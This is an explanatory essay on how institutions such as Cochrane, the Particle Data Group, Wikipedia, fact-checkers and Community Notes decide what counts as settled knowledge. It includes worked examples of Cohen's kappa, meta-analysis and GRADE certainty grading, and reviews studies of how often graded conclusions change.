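# How Fact-Curating Institutions Decide What Counts as Settled Knowledge

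## The institutions and what "settled" means to each

A fact-curating institution, or curator, selects claims, judges them and publishes the results so that other people can rely on them without redoing the work. Doctors consult Cochrane reviews, physicists take particle masses from a reference table, and almost everyone looks things up on Wikipedia. A curator treats a claim as settled when it states the claim as fact, in its own voice and without naming a rival view. Curators differ considerably in what they require before doing so and in how they handle objections.

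### Who judges, and who can object

Cochrane is an international non-profit that produces systematic reviews of health care. A systematic review uses a fixed protocol to find all the research on a question, then appraises and combines it. Cochrane was founded in 1993 and is named after the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Cochrane's *Our impact* reports 9,583 published reviews and 177,926 members and supporters; 66% of the World Health Organization's new guidelines of the past five years cite at least one of the reviews. Each review's authors, many of them unpaid researchers and clinicians, work with patients and Cochrane's editors to judge other people's research. Most important are randomised trials, which are experiments that assign participants to treatments by chance. Cochrane has never accepted commercial funding, according to its *Why our evidence is trusted*, and is funded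 mostly by subscriptions to its library. Any reader can submit a comment on a published review, but the editors decide what to do about it.

Physics has two reference tables that matter here. The first comes from the Particle Data Group, based at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which has published the properties of particles since 1957. In *The PDG Manual* (2025), the group describes several stages of review. Literature searchers scan about 30 journals for relevant papers. An "encoder" reads each paper and proposes an entry, and an "overseer" reads the same paper and discusses the entry with the encoder until they agree. One of the paper's authors then checks the draft entry and can suggest corrections. The 2024 edition held about 49,600 measurements, and the group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) reports 3,200 new ones from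 903 papers.

The other table covers the fundamental constants, such as the mass of the electron. Every four years, a task group of CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, fits all the relevant measurements and theory together. CODATA's *Mission and objectives* lists the next closing date for data as 31 December 2026. A physicist who thinks a constant is wrong generally publishes a better measurement before the deadline rather than appealing.

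Wikipedia is an encyclopedia written by volunteers, and its sister database, Wikidata, stores facts as short machine-readable statements (Marie Curie, date of birth, 7 November 1867). Whichever editors take part judge the claims, and Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires a reliable published source for each one. Anyone who disagrees can change the text or argue on the article's discussion page. Editors also make the rules, and they recently tightened those on machine-written text, as the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, described in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

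Professional fact-checkers are journalists who publish verdicts such as "false" or "half true" on statements made in public. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. A reporter and one or more editors decide each verdict using documents, official statistics, interviews with experts and whatever the speaker offers in defence. Many projects have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to have a corrections policy, so a politician who objects to a verdict appeals to the newsroom that issued it.

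Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot on the social network now called X. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate them. X displays a note only if an algorithm finds that people who normally disagree have both rated it helpful. Meta, which has introduced a similar programme, explains the idea with an example about sports fans. Two people have rated the same five football notes helpful, and a third has rated all five unhelpful. If all three like the next note, the third person's approval is the most informative.

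X's employees do not choose the notes. X tells users that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. The author of a post can request additional review of a note. The company now writes a large share of the candidates, however. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the programme's own engineers, reports that an AI writer they built produced 52% of the notes that human raters chose for display in June 2026.

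### What each curator means by "settled"

Cochrane treats a claim as settled when trials support it well. Review authors grade the certainty of each body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, so readers can see how well it supports the claim.

The Particle Data Group takes a similar approach but keeps two lists. Its full listings include any reported particle that has enough statistical merit and that better data have not disproved. Its summary tables, which most physicists use, include only the particles that the group considers well established. Although the group is the most quantitative of these institutions, it relies on expert opinion to decide which particles qualify as well established. Its *Introduction* (2024) to the tables calls this judgment "somewhat subjective" and says that the group can give no precise criteria for it.

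Wikipedia includes a claim because reliable publications support it, so its meaning of "settled" is further from "true" than many readers suppose. If those publications all share a mistake, an editor who copies it has followed the rule correctly.

Fact-checkers consider a claim settled when a journalist has investigated it and found it true or false. Of these procedures, only fact-checking directly tries to determine whether a particular person's statement is true as worded. It also relies on the fewest people to make the judgment.

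On Community Notes, "settled" means accepted by people who usually disagree. That is evidence of accuracy, since a slanted note should have trouble pleasing both camps, but acceptance and accuracy do not always coincide. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers alleged that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, citing screenshots of the Associated Press website taken during an update. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none cleared the rating process, so the rumour stayed open on Community Notes even though fact-checkers considered it settled.

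### One claim in front of every curator

Cochrane counts its work on magnesium sulphate among its successes. Its reviewers showed that the drug protects premature babies from cerebral palsy, and doctors now widely give it to women at risk of giving birth early.

Before Cochrane's reviewers could write that sentence, they had to prepare a protocol, search for every relevant trial, appraise each trial's weaknesses and combine the results into an estimate of the effect. They would have had to do the search even if one trial had been impressive. Their claim is also narrower than the one above because it concerns a particular group of women and their babies.

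The Particle Data Group's physics tables would never include a finding about a drug. If the group did cover medicine, it would want a number from a journal paper with a stated error, such as the ratio of the risk with the drug to the risk without it. The group can leave out a measurement that has no stated error or that depends on another result already in the table.

A Wikipedia editor can cite a reliable medical source instead of the trials, and the Cochrane review is an excellent one. A Wikidata editor would link the drug's entry to the condition's entry, preferably with a reference, although the software doesn't require one. The link could easily omit the restriction to premature birth.

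A fact-checker rates a claim that somebody has made, in the context in which they made it. If a wellness account posted "magnesium prevents cerebral palsy" beside a photograph of supplement tablets, the fact-checker would find the Cochrane review, ring an obstetrician, and quite possibly rate the post "misleading", because the trials did not test tablets from a health-food shop. If a health minister made the same claim about hospital treatment, the fact-checker might rate it "true".

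Community Notes differs from the other institutions. Its contributors write notes on posts that may mislead, so a true claim about magnesium sulphate would normally attract no note. The claim could appear as fact only in a note correcting a post that said the drug was useless. That note would also need enough ratings. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. A note on an obscure post about obstetrics might well stay undecided permanently because too few people rated it, even if nobody opposed it.

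Claims that something does *not* work are even harder to transfer from one curator to another. Cochrane's review of ivermectin for COVID-19 found no evidence to support using the drug. A fact-checker rating the sentence "ivermectin prevents COVID-19" could use that finding to defend either "false" or "unproven". The two ratings mean different things, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which one the evidence supports.

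### Five measures

**Accuracy** is the share of a curator's settled claims that are true. Measuring it requires an independent way to find out what is true, usually a panel of experts or another curator. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of a set of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

**Coverage** is the share of relevant claims on which a curator has ruled. Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the ratings company NewsGuard looked for notes on false election claims on X and found none on 93.1% of them (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Even leaving aside the different subjects and years, this does not contradict the 97%, because a curator can be right nearly every time it rules but rule on very few claims.

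**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that hold up. Physicists can test it most directly, because the Particle Data Group intends each value's error bar to have a 68.3% chance of containing the true value. The group is well calibrated if later, better measurements put the true value inside the bar about 68 times in 100, and overconfident if they do so only 50 times. Cochrane grades certainty in words, so anyone testing its grades must first decide how often a "high" certainty conclusion should hold up.

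**Stability** is how often a published conclusion survives new evidence unchanged. Counting changed conclusions is not enough to measure it, because a conclusion can also stay unchanged when nobody checks it against new evidence. For example, a review from 2010 might pool three small trials and conclude that a drug works. If a large trial finds no effect in 2015 and nobody updates the review, the count would give the review a perfect score even though its conclusion is wrong.

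Every curator has some of this false stability, because updating takes time. According to NIST, the American standards institute that publishes the constants, the current set became available on 20 May 2024. It rests on data up to the end of 2022, and no later measurement has changed it. CODATA plans to release the next set in early 2027, though the last one took almost seventeen months from closing date to release. Cochrane is trying to shorten the wait in medicine. On 10 November 2026, it announced its handbook's first chapter on "living" systematic reviews, which authors keep updating as new studies come out.

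**Agreement** is how often two judges give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two fact-checkers, A and B, rate the same 100 claims:

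| | B rates "false" | B rates "true" |
|---|---|---|
| A rates "false" | 80 | 8 |
| A rates "true" | 8 | 4 |

The two checkers agree on 84 of the 100 claims, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.84. Each of them answers "false" 88 times. By chance, both would say "false" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 of the claims and "true" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014, so the expected agreement, p_e, is about 0.789. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or roughly 0.24, which is poor. The checkers look consistent mainly because they both say "false" so often.

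If they instead agree on 42 "false" and 42 "true" claims and disagree on the other 16, eight each way, raw agreement is still 84%, but p_e falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.68. Comparing kappas from different studies is therefore not very informative unless the mix of verdicts is similar. Fact-checkers often have a lopsided mix because they tend to pick claims that look wrong.

### Agreement without accuracy

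Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the judges are right. If two curators each get 10% of true-or-false claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of claims, and only about one in eighty of those shared answers will be wrong. If both instead copy their answers from a single source that is wrong 10% of the time, they will agree on every claim, but one in ten of their shared answers will be wrong.

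Curators use one another's work. Borenstein and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that notes about already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. DiResta's note-writing program often cannot open election officials' websites, which block automated visitors, so it waits for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. When a note, a fact-check and an encyclopedia article agree, they may rest on one piece of evidence or three, and their agreement alone does not show which. The Particle Data Group's rules allow it to exclude a measurement that is not independent of the others, but a person comparing a Wikipedia article with a fact-check has to trace the citations by hand.

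The same problem affects AI systems when developers train or test them against an anchor, a curated set of facts treated as true. Where the anchor is wrong, developers penalize the system for a correct answer and reward it for repeating the mistake.

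## How a systematic review grades a body of evidence

Cochrane's reviewers grade their findings only at the end of a long procedure, and the earlier steps matter because a careful grade is of little use if it is based on the wrong set of trials. *Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews* (Higgins, Lasserson and colleagues, 2023) sets 75 standards for conducting a new review. Reviewers must meet the "mandatory" standards unless they can justify an exception, but they can skip the "highly desirable" ones without giving a reason.

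### From the question to the trials

Reviewers first decide which patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes the review will cover. They publish these choices and their planned methods in a protocol. Otherwise, they could look at the results and then choose the outcome on which a drug did best, without readers knowing. The summary table includes up to seven outcomes, and each keeps its row even if no trial measured it, so readers can see when evidence on deaths or side effects is missing.

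The authors then search for studies. Journals alone are a biased sample because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published there, so the authors also search reports, dissertations and conference abstracts. Questions about harms may need a separate search because randomised trials often miss rare harms.

At least two people, working independently, then decide which studies qualify. Cochrane requires this to reduce mistakes and to stop one person's biases from shaping the selection. In a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 participants screened abstracts from two published reviews and made 24,942 decisions. If two such screeners made mistakes independently, and either could keep a study in, together they would miss less than 2% of the relevant studies. The real figure is probably higher, because a badly written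 abstract can mislead both of them. Cochrane makes a second screener mandatory for the final decision but only desirable for the first pass through titles and abstracts, even though the trial found that single screeners miss studies at that stage.

At least two reviewers, again working independently, then copy the results out of each study. Using two reviewers is mandatory for outcome data but only desirable for descriptive details, such as where a trial took place. A typical mistake is to enter a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation, which makes a trial look far more precise than it was. The reviewers also watch for fraudulent and retracted studies.

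Finally, the reviewers judge each trial's risk of bias as "low", "some concerns" or "high". They check whether the researchers assigned patients at random, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and staff knew who was getting the treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they measured. Reviewers need these checks even when the trials agree, because the trials may all share the same flaw.

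### Pooling three small trials

Suppose three trials have tested an invented drug against nausea after surgery:

| Trial | Nausea with drug | Nausea without drug | Risk ratio | Log risk ratio (Y) | Standard error (SE) | Weight (1/SE²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.70 | −0.357 | 0.318 | 9.9 |
| B | 24 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.248 | 16.2 |
| C | 26 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.65 | −0.431 | 0.231 | 18.7 |

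The risk ratio is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. Statisticians use its natural logarithm so that halving and doubling a risk are equally far from zero. The standard error measures how much chance could have moved the result. For trial A, its square is 1/14 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100 = 0.101.

None of these trials is convincing alone, because all three 95% confidence intervals include 1, which means no effect. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with a result. For trial B, it runs from 0.49 to 1.30, or from roughly halving the risk to raising it by 30%.

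The usual way to combine them is the inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

This is a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Here it gives:

(9.9 × −0.357 + 16.2 × −0.223 + 18.7 × −0.431) / (9.9 + 16.2 + 18.7) = −0.339

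The pooled standard error is 1/√44.8, or 0.149, so the 95% confidence interval is −0.339 ± 1.96 × 0.149, or about −0.63 to −0.05. Converted back from logarithms, the risk ratio is 0.71, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.95. This interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, although each of the three trials was inconclusive on its own. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trials, about 200 would feel sick without the drug and 142 with it.

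This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between trials and estimates how much it varies. In this example, the results differ by no more than chance would produce, so both analyses give the same answer. I², a common measure of disagreement, is the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain, and here it is zero.

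But three trials are too few to estimate such variation well, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. Deeks and colleagues give an example of three trials that all found a benefit, but of widely different sizes. One standard method produces an interval containing only benefit, while another produces one that runs from large benefit to large harm. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers with so few trials to compare the two methods.

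Pooling reduces random error but not bias. If the patients in trial C knew they had taken the drug and so reported less nausea, the pooled average includes that error, and the narrower interval makes the average look more trustworthy.

### How GRADE works

Reviewers handle such problems with GRADE, a system that a group of methodologists and clinicians began developing in 2000. More than 100 organisations now use it. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) defines certainty as how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest.

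Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately. In the handbook's sample table on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence on symptomless clots in the deep veins is rated high. The evidence on clots in veins near the skin is rated moderate because the confidence interval includes a small increase in risk. The evidence on swelling is rated low because the researchers measured it with an unvalidated scale and knew who had worn the stockings.

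Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers usually take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, under five headings:

- Risk of bias. The handbook takes off two levels for evidence on back surgery from a single trial, in which surgeons who knew the treatment rated the results crudely and staff could have foreseen the assignments.
- Inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why. If there is an explanation, reviewers should split the evidence instead. Surgery to clear a neck artery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, but it appears to harm people with neither.
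- Indirectness, when the trials answer a slightly different question. For example, a review might cover everyone with heart disease, but most of the trials might have enrolled people who also had diabetes.
- Imprecision, when there are too few patients or events. One rule of thumb asks for 400 events.
- Publication bias, when unfavourable studies are probably missing. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids reported large benefits but enrolled only 1,432 patients in all, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them.

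Observational studies compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. These studies start at "low" because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Reviewers can raise the grade for a large effect, roughly a doubling or halving of the risk. Observational studies found that bicycle helmets cut the odds of head injury by 69%, which is enough for a grade of "moderate". A dose-response pattern can also raise the grade. People taking the painkiller rofecoxib had 33% more heart attacks and similar events at low doses, and more than twice as many at high doses.

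A third reason for raising the grade is that the likely biases would all make the observed effect look smaller. Studies of 38 million patients found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in private not-for-profit ones. The not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, so the true difference may be even larger.

### Grading the invented drug

Two competent reviewers, Ruth and Omar, now grade the evidence on nausea. Trials A and B hid treatment assignments from patients and staff, but trial C did not. The results agree, the patients are the kind the review covers, and neither reviewer suspects that studies are missing.

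Omar notes that the two well-run trials supply 58% of the weight. The handbook allows "high" when most of the evidence comes from studies at low risk of bias, so he takes nothing off. Ruth recalculates without trial C and gets a risk ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.12. The conclusion therefore depends on trial C, whose patients knew what they were taking when they described how sick they felt, so she takes off one level for risk of bias. Both reviewers take off one level for imprecision, because the trials recorded only 154 cases of nausea. Omar's grade is "moderate" and Ruth's is "low".

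Reviewers could reach the opposite judgment even on imprecision. The handbook allows them to replace the rule of thumb with a calculation of how many patients one adequate trial would need. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs about 1,800 patients to detect a 25% reduction in nausea, but only about 650 to detect a 40% reduction. The three trials enrolled 900 patients in total, which is too few for the smaller reduction but enough for the larger one.

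The grade also depends on which claim the reviewers are grading. *GRADE approach*, an encyclopedia article, describes certainty in GRADE's newer terms, as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The whole interval for the invented drug lies below 1, which supports the claim that the drug helps at all. But the interval includes values on both sides of 0.75, so the same data give much weaker support to the claim that the drug prevents at least a quarter of cases. Two reviewers who hadn't agreed on which claim to grade could give different grades without either making a mistake.

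### From grade to sentence

Cochrane's kidney group gives its authors a grid of standard sentences, arranged by certainty and size of effect (Cochrane Kidney and Transplant, 2017). For a benefit, the wording is "reduces" at high certainty and "probably reduces" at moderate certainty. At low certainty, Cochrane's authors typically write "may reduce", and at very low certainty they say that they are uncertain. Readers would learn from Omar's review that the drug *probably* reduces nausea, and from Ruth's that it *may*.

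"Probably makes little or no difference" means that reviewers are moderately certain that any effect is too small to matter. This finding about the treatment differs from saying that the trials were too weak to show anything. That distinction was central to the later dispute over Cochrane's review of face masks. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues give "possibly large but non-significant results" as an example of the confusing phrases they wanted to replace in *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*. Cochrane now tells authors in its standards to avoid distinguishing between "significant" and "non-significant" results. An author using those terms could have reported that trial B showed no significant effect, even though its result is compatible with halving the risk.

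Only "reduces" without a qualifier marks a claim as settled. Anyone who copies a moderate-certainty finding into a database without the "probably" wrongly presents it as settled.

Before publication, Cochrane's editors check the review using checklists that incorporate the standards, and outside reviewers look for errors its authors missed. Specialists in research methods may also take part. *Spotlight on Cochrane Methods Groups 2026* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that Cochrane's group on adverse effects commented on how authors had evaluated harms and advised on searches and study designs. Authors must also disclose their financial and non-financial interests.

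The published review has its summary table before the background and includes a plain-language summary. Authors also supply their search strategies and analyses so that other researchers can check the work.

### Is the scale more than opinion?

Ruth and Omar each made several judgments, but a reader may see only "low" or "moderate", which looks like a measurement. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011) accept in *GRADE guidelines* that the system still requires judgment. Their colleagues defend it in Cochrane's handbook on the grounds that it makes the judgment transparent. Review authors have to justify every change of grade, and ideally two people grade independently, then reach a consensus.

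This answer works well for someone who reads the explanations. A doctor who thinks Ruth was too harsh on trial C can find her reason and mentally restore the level. The answer is much less helpful to someone who sees only the word "low" in a guideline. The equal steps are also a convention. An unblinded trial and a shortage of patients can each lower the grade by one level, even if one of them distorts the estimate far more. Researchers have to measure whether findings graded "high" hold up better than the rest against new evidence, because the rules can't establish this.

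### Should trials come first?

Nutrition researchers have been among the critics of GRADE's preference for randomised trials. Atherosclerosis, the slow narrowing of the arteries, develops over decades, and few people will follow an assigned diet for that long. According to *GRADE approach*, the critics say the system undervalues observational studies of such questions and overlooks the weaknesses of trials.

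GRADE's developers reply that observational evidence can earn a "high" rating. Under their newer guidance, reviewers can start observational studies at "high" too if they use ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing the biases that come from not randomising. In February 2026 the group published further guidance on using randomised and observational studies together.

Schünemann and colleagues say, however, that reviewers using ROBINS-I should generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which puts the evidence back at "low". They say there are very few examples where a smaller reduction is appropriate. Non-randomised evidence can therefore be rated "high" in principle, but a typical study of diet and heart disease rarely will be. Whether that is a fault depends on how often such studies mislead, which the critics and GRADE's developers disagree about.

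A related objection concerns mechanism, meaning knowledge of how a treatment works in the body. A well-understood mechanism is not among GRADE's three reasons for raising a grade, so strong laboratory evidence cannot raise a finding's grade by itself. One of the handbook's examples suggests a possible reason for this caution. The diabetes drug phenformin causes a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, and doctors reasonably suspected that the closely related metformin did the same, but very large observational studies found no such link at ordinary doses. The example also counts against the view that GRADE accepts only trials as strong evidence, since the handbook suggests rating that observational evidence "moderate" or even "high".

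### What AI tools may do

Cochrane lets authors use AI in a review if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour. Flemyng (2025) set out the policy in a joint statement for Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews. A person must oversee the work, and the authors remain responsible for all of it, including the decision to use AI.

The statement does not exclude AI from any stage. Authors must declare its use wherever it makes or suggests a judgment, including decisions on which studies qualify, data extraction, risk of bias, GRADE ratings and plain-language summaries. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. A declaration should name the tool, its version and the date of use, justify the choice and describe any known limitations. Authors should plan this in the protocol, and they may need to pilot the tool on their own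 review first. Separate guidance called RAISE covers acceptable and unacceptable uses, and its fourth version came out in March 2026.

Flemyng suggests that in rapid reviews, where a single author often screens the abstracts, an AI tool could act as the second reviewer and catch some of the studies the author misses. That would work best if the author decided before seeing the tool's output. A person who merely approves a machine's suggestions provides oversight, but not the independent second opinion that Cochrane's screening rule requires.

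Evidence on how well the tools perform is still incomplete. In its annual methods report, Cochrane (2026) describes CESAR, a study that tests several of them in ongoing reviews against performance thresholds. In September, Cochrane expected findings before the end of the year. In the meantime, review authors who want to use a tool have to find or produce their own evidence that it is good enough.

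## How often graded conclusions change, and what the grading misses

Cochrane keeps the old versions of its reviews, so researchers can check whether a conclusion changed between versions. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, re-examined 362 reviews from a 1998 issue of Cochrane's database four years later. Authors had updated 254 of them. Two investigators independently compared the conclusions and counted a change only if it altered the meaning, not just the wording. They found that the conclusions had changed in 23 of the updated reviews, or 9%.

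*The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, by Bastian, Doust and colleagues, reports an even lower rate. Of 177 reviews updated in 2003, only five (2.8%) had major changes to their conclusions.

### Why update rates understate error

The 9% figure includes many reviews that had little chance of changing. Of the 254 updates, 117 involved a new search but added no new studies. All 23 changes came from the other 137, so the rate among reviews with new studies was 17%.

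The 108 reviews that nobody updated are a bigger problem. If new trials appeared on those questions and overturned conclusions as often as on the others, about ten more reviews were wrong or out of date in 2002, and the count of 23 includes none of them. French and colleagues accept that the bias could run in either direction. Review authors who hear of a contradictory trial might hurry to update, which would make the updated reviews more likely than the rest to change their conclusions, or they might be too busy to update at all. French and colleagues think the true rate is close to 9%, which is plausible over four years but much less so over longer gaps. At the end of 2018, the median review in Bastian and colleagues' cohort had gone seven years without an update.

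A conclusion can also change when the earlier one was not a mistake. In four of French and colleagues' 23 cases, the research question or the outcomes had changed. *When and how to update systematic reviews*, a consensus statement from 2016, describes a Cochrane review of iron supplements and malaria. The first version, which was vague but not wrong, reported no significant difference in malaria between iron and placebo. After updating the review and adding a GRADE assessment, the reviewers could say with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases.

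Conclusions also don't follow statistical significance closely. French and colleagues could compare the main result before and after the update in 119 of the reviews that added new studies. The result gained or lost significance in 11, but the conclusion changed in only four of those. The conclusion also changed in ten reviews where significance stayed the same, usually because of some other outcome. This matters for the two tests of GRADE as a forecast discussed below, which rely partly on significance.

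### When Cochrane called a review "stable"

Cochrane first hoped to update every review at least once a year. It moved to every two years in 2000, and by 2019 it no longer expected updates on a fixed schedule. Between 2006 and 2019, its editors could label a review "stable", which meant that they had stopped updating it but thought it "highly likely to maintain its current relevance" for years. Cochrane's handbook allowed this either when a newer treatment had replaced the one under review, or when the conclusion was so certain that new information would not change it and nobody foresaw any harms.

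The second situation is about as close as Cochrane has come to declaring a question closed, and it was rare. Bastian and Hemkens (2019), in *Enough evidence and other endings*, counted 507 stable reviews among 7,645. For about two-thirds of them, the stated reason was that little or no new research was likely, or that new studies would be only occasional. Only 39, or 0.5% of all Cochrane reviews, were labelled stable because of a firm conclusion. Use of the label also varied widely among Cochrane's 53 editorial groups. One group had applied it to 219 reviews, while 20 had applied it to none.

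In more than half of the 39 reviews with firm conclusions, the authors still called for more research on the question they had supposedly closed. Of the 14 reviews with a GRADE table, only three combined a "high" rating for their best evidence with a statement that no further research was needed. In six, the best evidence was rated "moderate". Bastian and Hemkens suspect that some authors had confused the prediction that nobody would run a strong enough trial with the prediction that such a trial would not change the answer.

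Only two of the 39 reviews reported a formal method for deciding that the evidence was sufficient. One possible method is trial sequential analysis, which treats a growing meta-analysis like a single trial that researchers check at intervals. It sets a target number of patients and requires stronger results at early checks, because each extra check adds a chance of a false positive. But Cochrane's 2019 handbook discouraged its use in updates unless a review's authors had planned it in advance as a secondary analysis, and fewer than 5% of the protocols then in Cochrane's database mentioned it.

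Of 180 reviews that carried the label "stable" in 2013, 16 had lost it by 2019 and returned to normal status. Two of those had changed their conclusions because of new studies, and a third lost the label after a reader objected that its firm conclusion was unjustified. Two changes in 180 is a low rate, but editors used the label to stop updates, so in many cases nobody was looking for new trials that could have contradicted the conclusions.

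In 2019, Cochrane replaced the label with "no update planned". Editors can choose from five reasons for using it, none of which is that there is already enough evidence.

### Testing the grades as forecasts

GRADE's developers originally defined "high" as meaning that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Researchers can test this forecast, but they first have to decide how often a "high" estimate should stay stable. For this, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, used the answers of 208 people who produce or use systematic reviews. These experts expected at least 86% of "high" estimates to stay stable, but no more than 33% of those with the lowest grade.

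Gartlehner and colleagues then took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded "high", each with more than eight trials, and removed the later trials to recreate the evidence as it stood earlier. One document might contain only the first four trials, and another the first six. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the resulting 160 documents. Two people graded each document independently, without knowing what the later trials had found. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

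Gartlehner and colleagues then treated the full set of trials as the truth. They counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the full set in statistical significance and had a similar effect size, and they tried three definitions of "similar". Depending on the definition, they found that 71% or 76% of the "high" estimates were stable, well short of 86%. Of the estimates at the bottom of the scale, 54% were stable on the strictest definition, far more than the experts expected.

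They also measured discrimination, which is how well the grades separate estimates that will last from those that won't. The C-index takes every possible pair of one stable and one unstable estimate and asks how often the stable one had the better grade:

C = (pairs where the stable estimate had the better grade + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose reviewers grade ten estimates "high" and ten "low", and eight of the "high" and six of the "low" ones prove stable. Pairing each of the 14 stable estimates with each of the six unstable ones gives 84 pairs. The stable estimate has the better grade in 32 pairs and the worse grade in 12, and the other 40 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the C-index is (32 + 20) / 84, or 0.62. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, where tossing a coin would score 0.5.

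This is a poor result, but the figures for "high" rest on only the 17 documents that reviewers gave that grade. Of these, 71% is 12 documents and 76% is 13, while 15 would have met the experts' expectation. The 17 were not quite independent, but even if they had been, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 90%.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues, reports a better result for evidence graded "high". They examined 150 Cochrane reviews that were updated with new data between 2016 and 2021, using the reviews' own published grades. They counted a result as unchanged if its direction and statistical significance stayed the same.

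| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

Estimates graded "high" also changed very little. The odds ratio, a measure of effect similar to the risk ratio, typically changed by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the lower grades.

### Why the two tests disagree

Gartlehner and colleagues required the size of the effect to stay similar, while Djulbegovic and colleagues, for their 93% figure, required only that its direction and significance hold. A drug whose apparent benefit shrank by half could fail the first test and pass the second.

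The two studies also tested estimates against different amounts of new evidence. In the 2015 study, an early estimate might rest on four trials and then be tested against all the later ones at once. In the 2024 study, each estimate was tested only against what had appeared between two versions of a review. The standard error of the typical "high" estimate fell by 13%, equivalent to about a third more information. The original trials therefore still supplied roughly three-quarters of the weight in the new average, so some of that 93% reflects the overlap between the old and new averages rather than good judgment.

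The 2015 sample probably also made low-graded evidence look more reliable than it usually is. Every question in the sample eventually had at least nine trials and a "high" grade from Cochrane's authors. Early, weak evidence on such questions may well be right more often than weak evidence in general, much of which concerns questions that nobody ever settles.

Another oddity in the 2024 results is that "very low" estimates survived more often than "low" ones. Statistical significance is probably part of the reason. If three tiny trials are inconclusive and a fourth is too, the result counts as "unchanged", even though nobody has learned whether the treatment works.

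The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. Applying the C-index formula to the 2024 counts gives about 0.60, barely better than the 2015 score. Conclusions graded "high" change noticeably less often than the rest, but most pairs in the calculation involve two lower grades, which hardly predict change. A doctor can reasonably take "high" as a sign that the answer is unlikely to change. The difference between "moderate" and "very low" is much less useful as a forecast, even though Cochrane's authors word their conclusions quite differently for each. The number of separate problems the review authors had recorded predicted change slightly better than the grades did. Results were unchanged in 93.2% of reviews with no problems, 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three.

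In an earlier study, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) looked at changes in the grades themselves across 207 pairs of original and updated reviews. They found that the odds of a later change were about twice as high for "low" and "very low" grades as for "moderate" and "high" ones. No review fell from "high" or "moderate" to "very low". But the average effect barely changed, whether the grade went up or down, and they took this as a sign that appraisal methods urgently need refining.

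That conclusion seems too strong. A low grade means an estimate could be wrong in either direction, so errors can cancel out in the average. The data were also thin. Among reviews whose grade fell, the confidence interval for the average shift ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so the odds ratio could have halved, doubled, or changed by anything in between.

### How few treatments reach "high"

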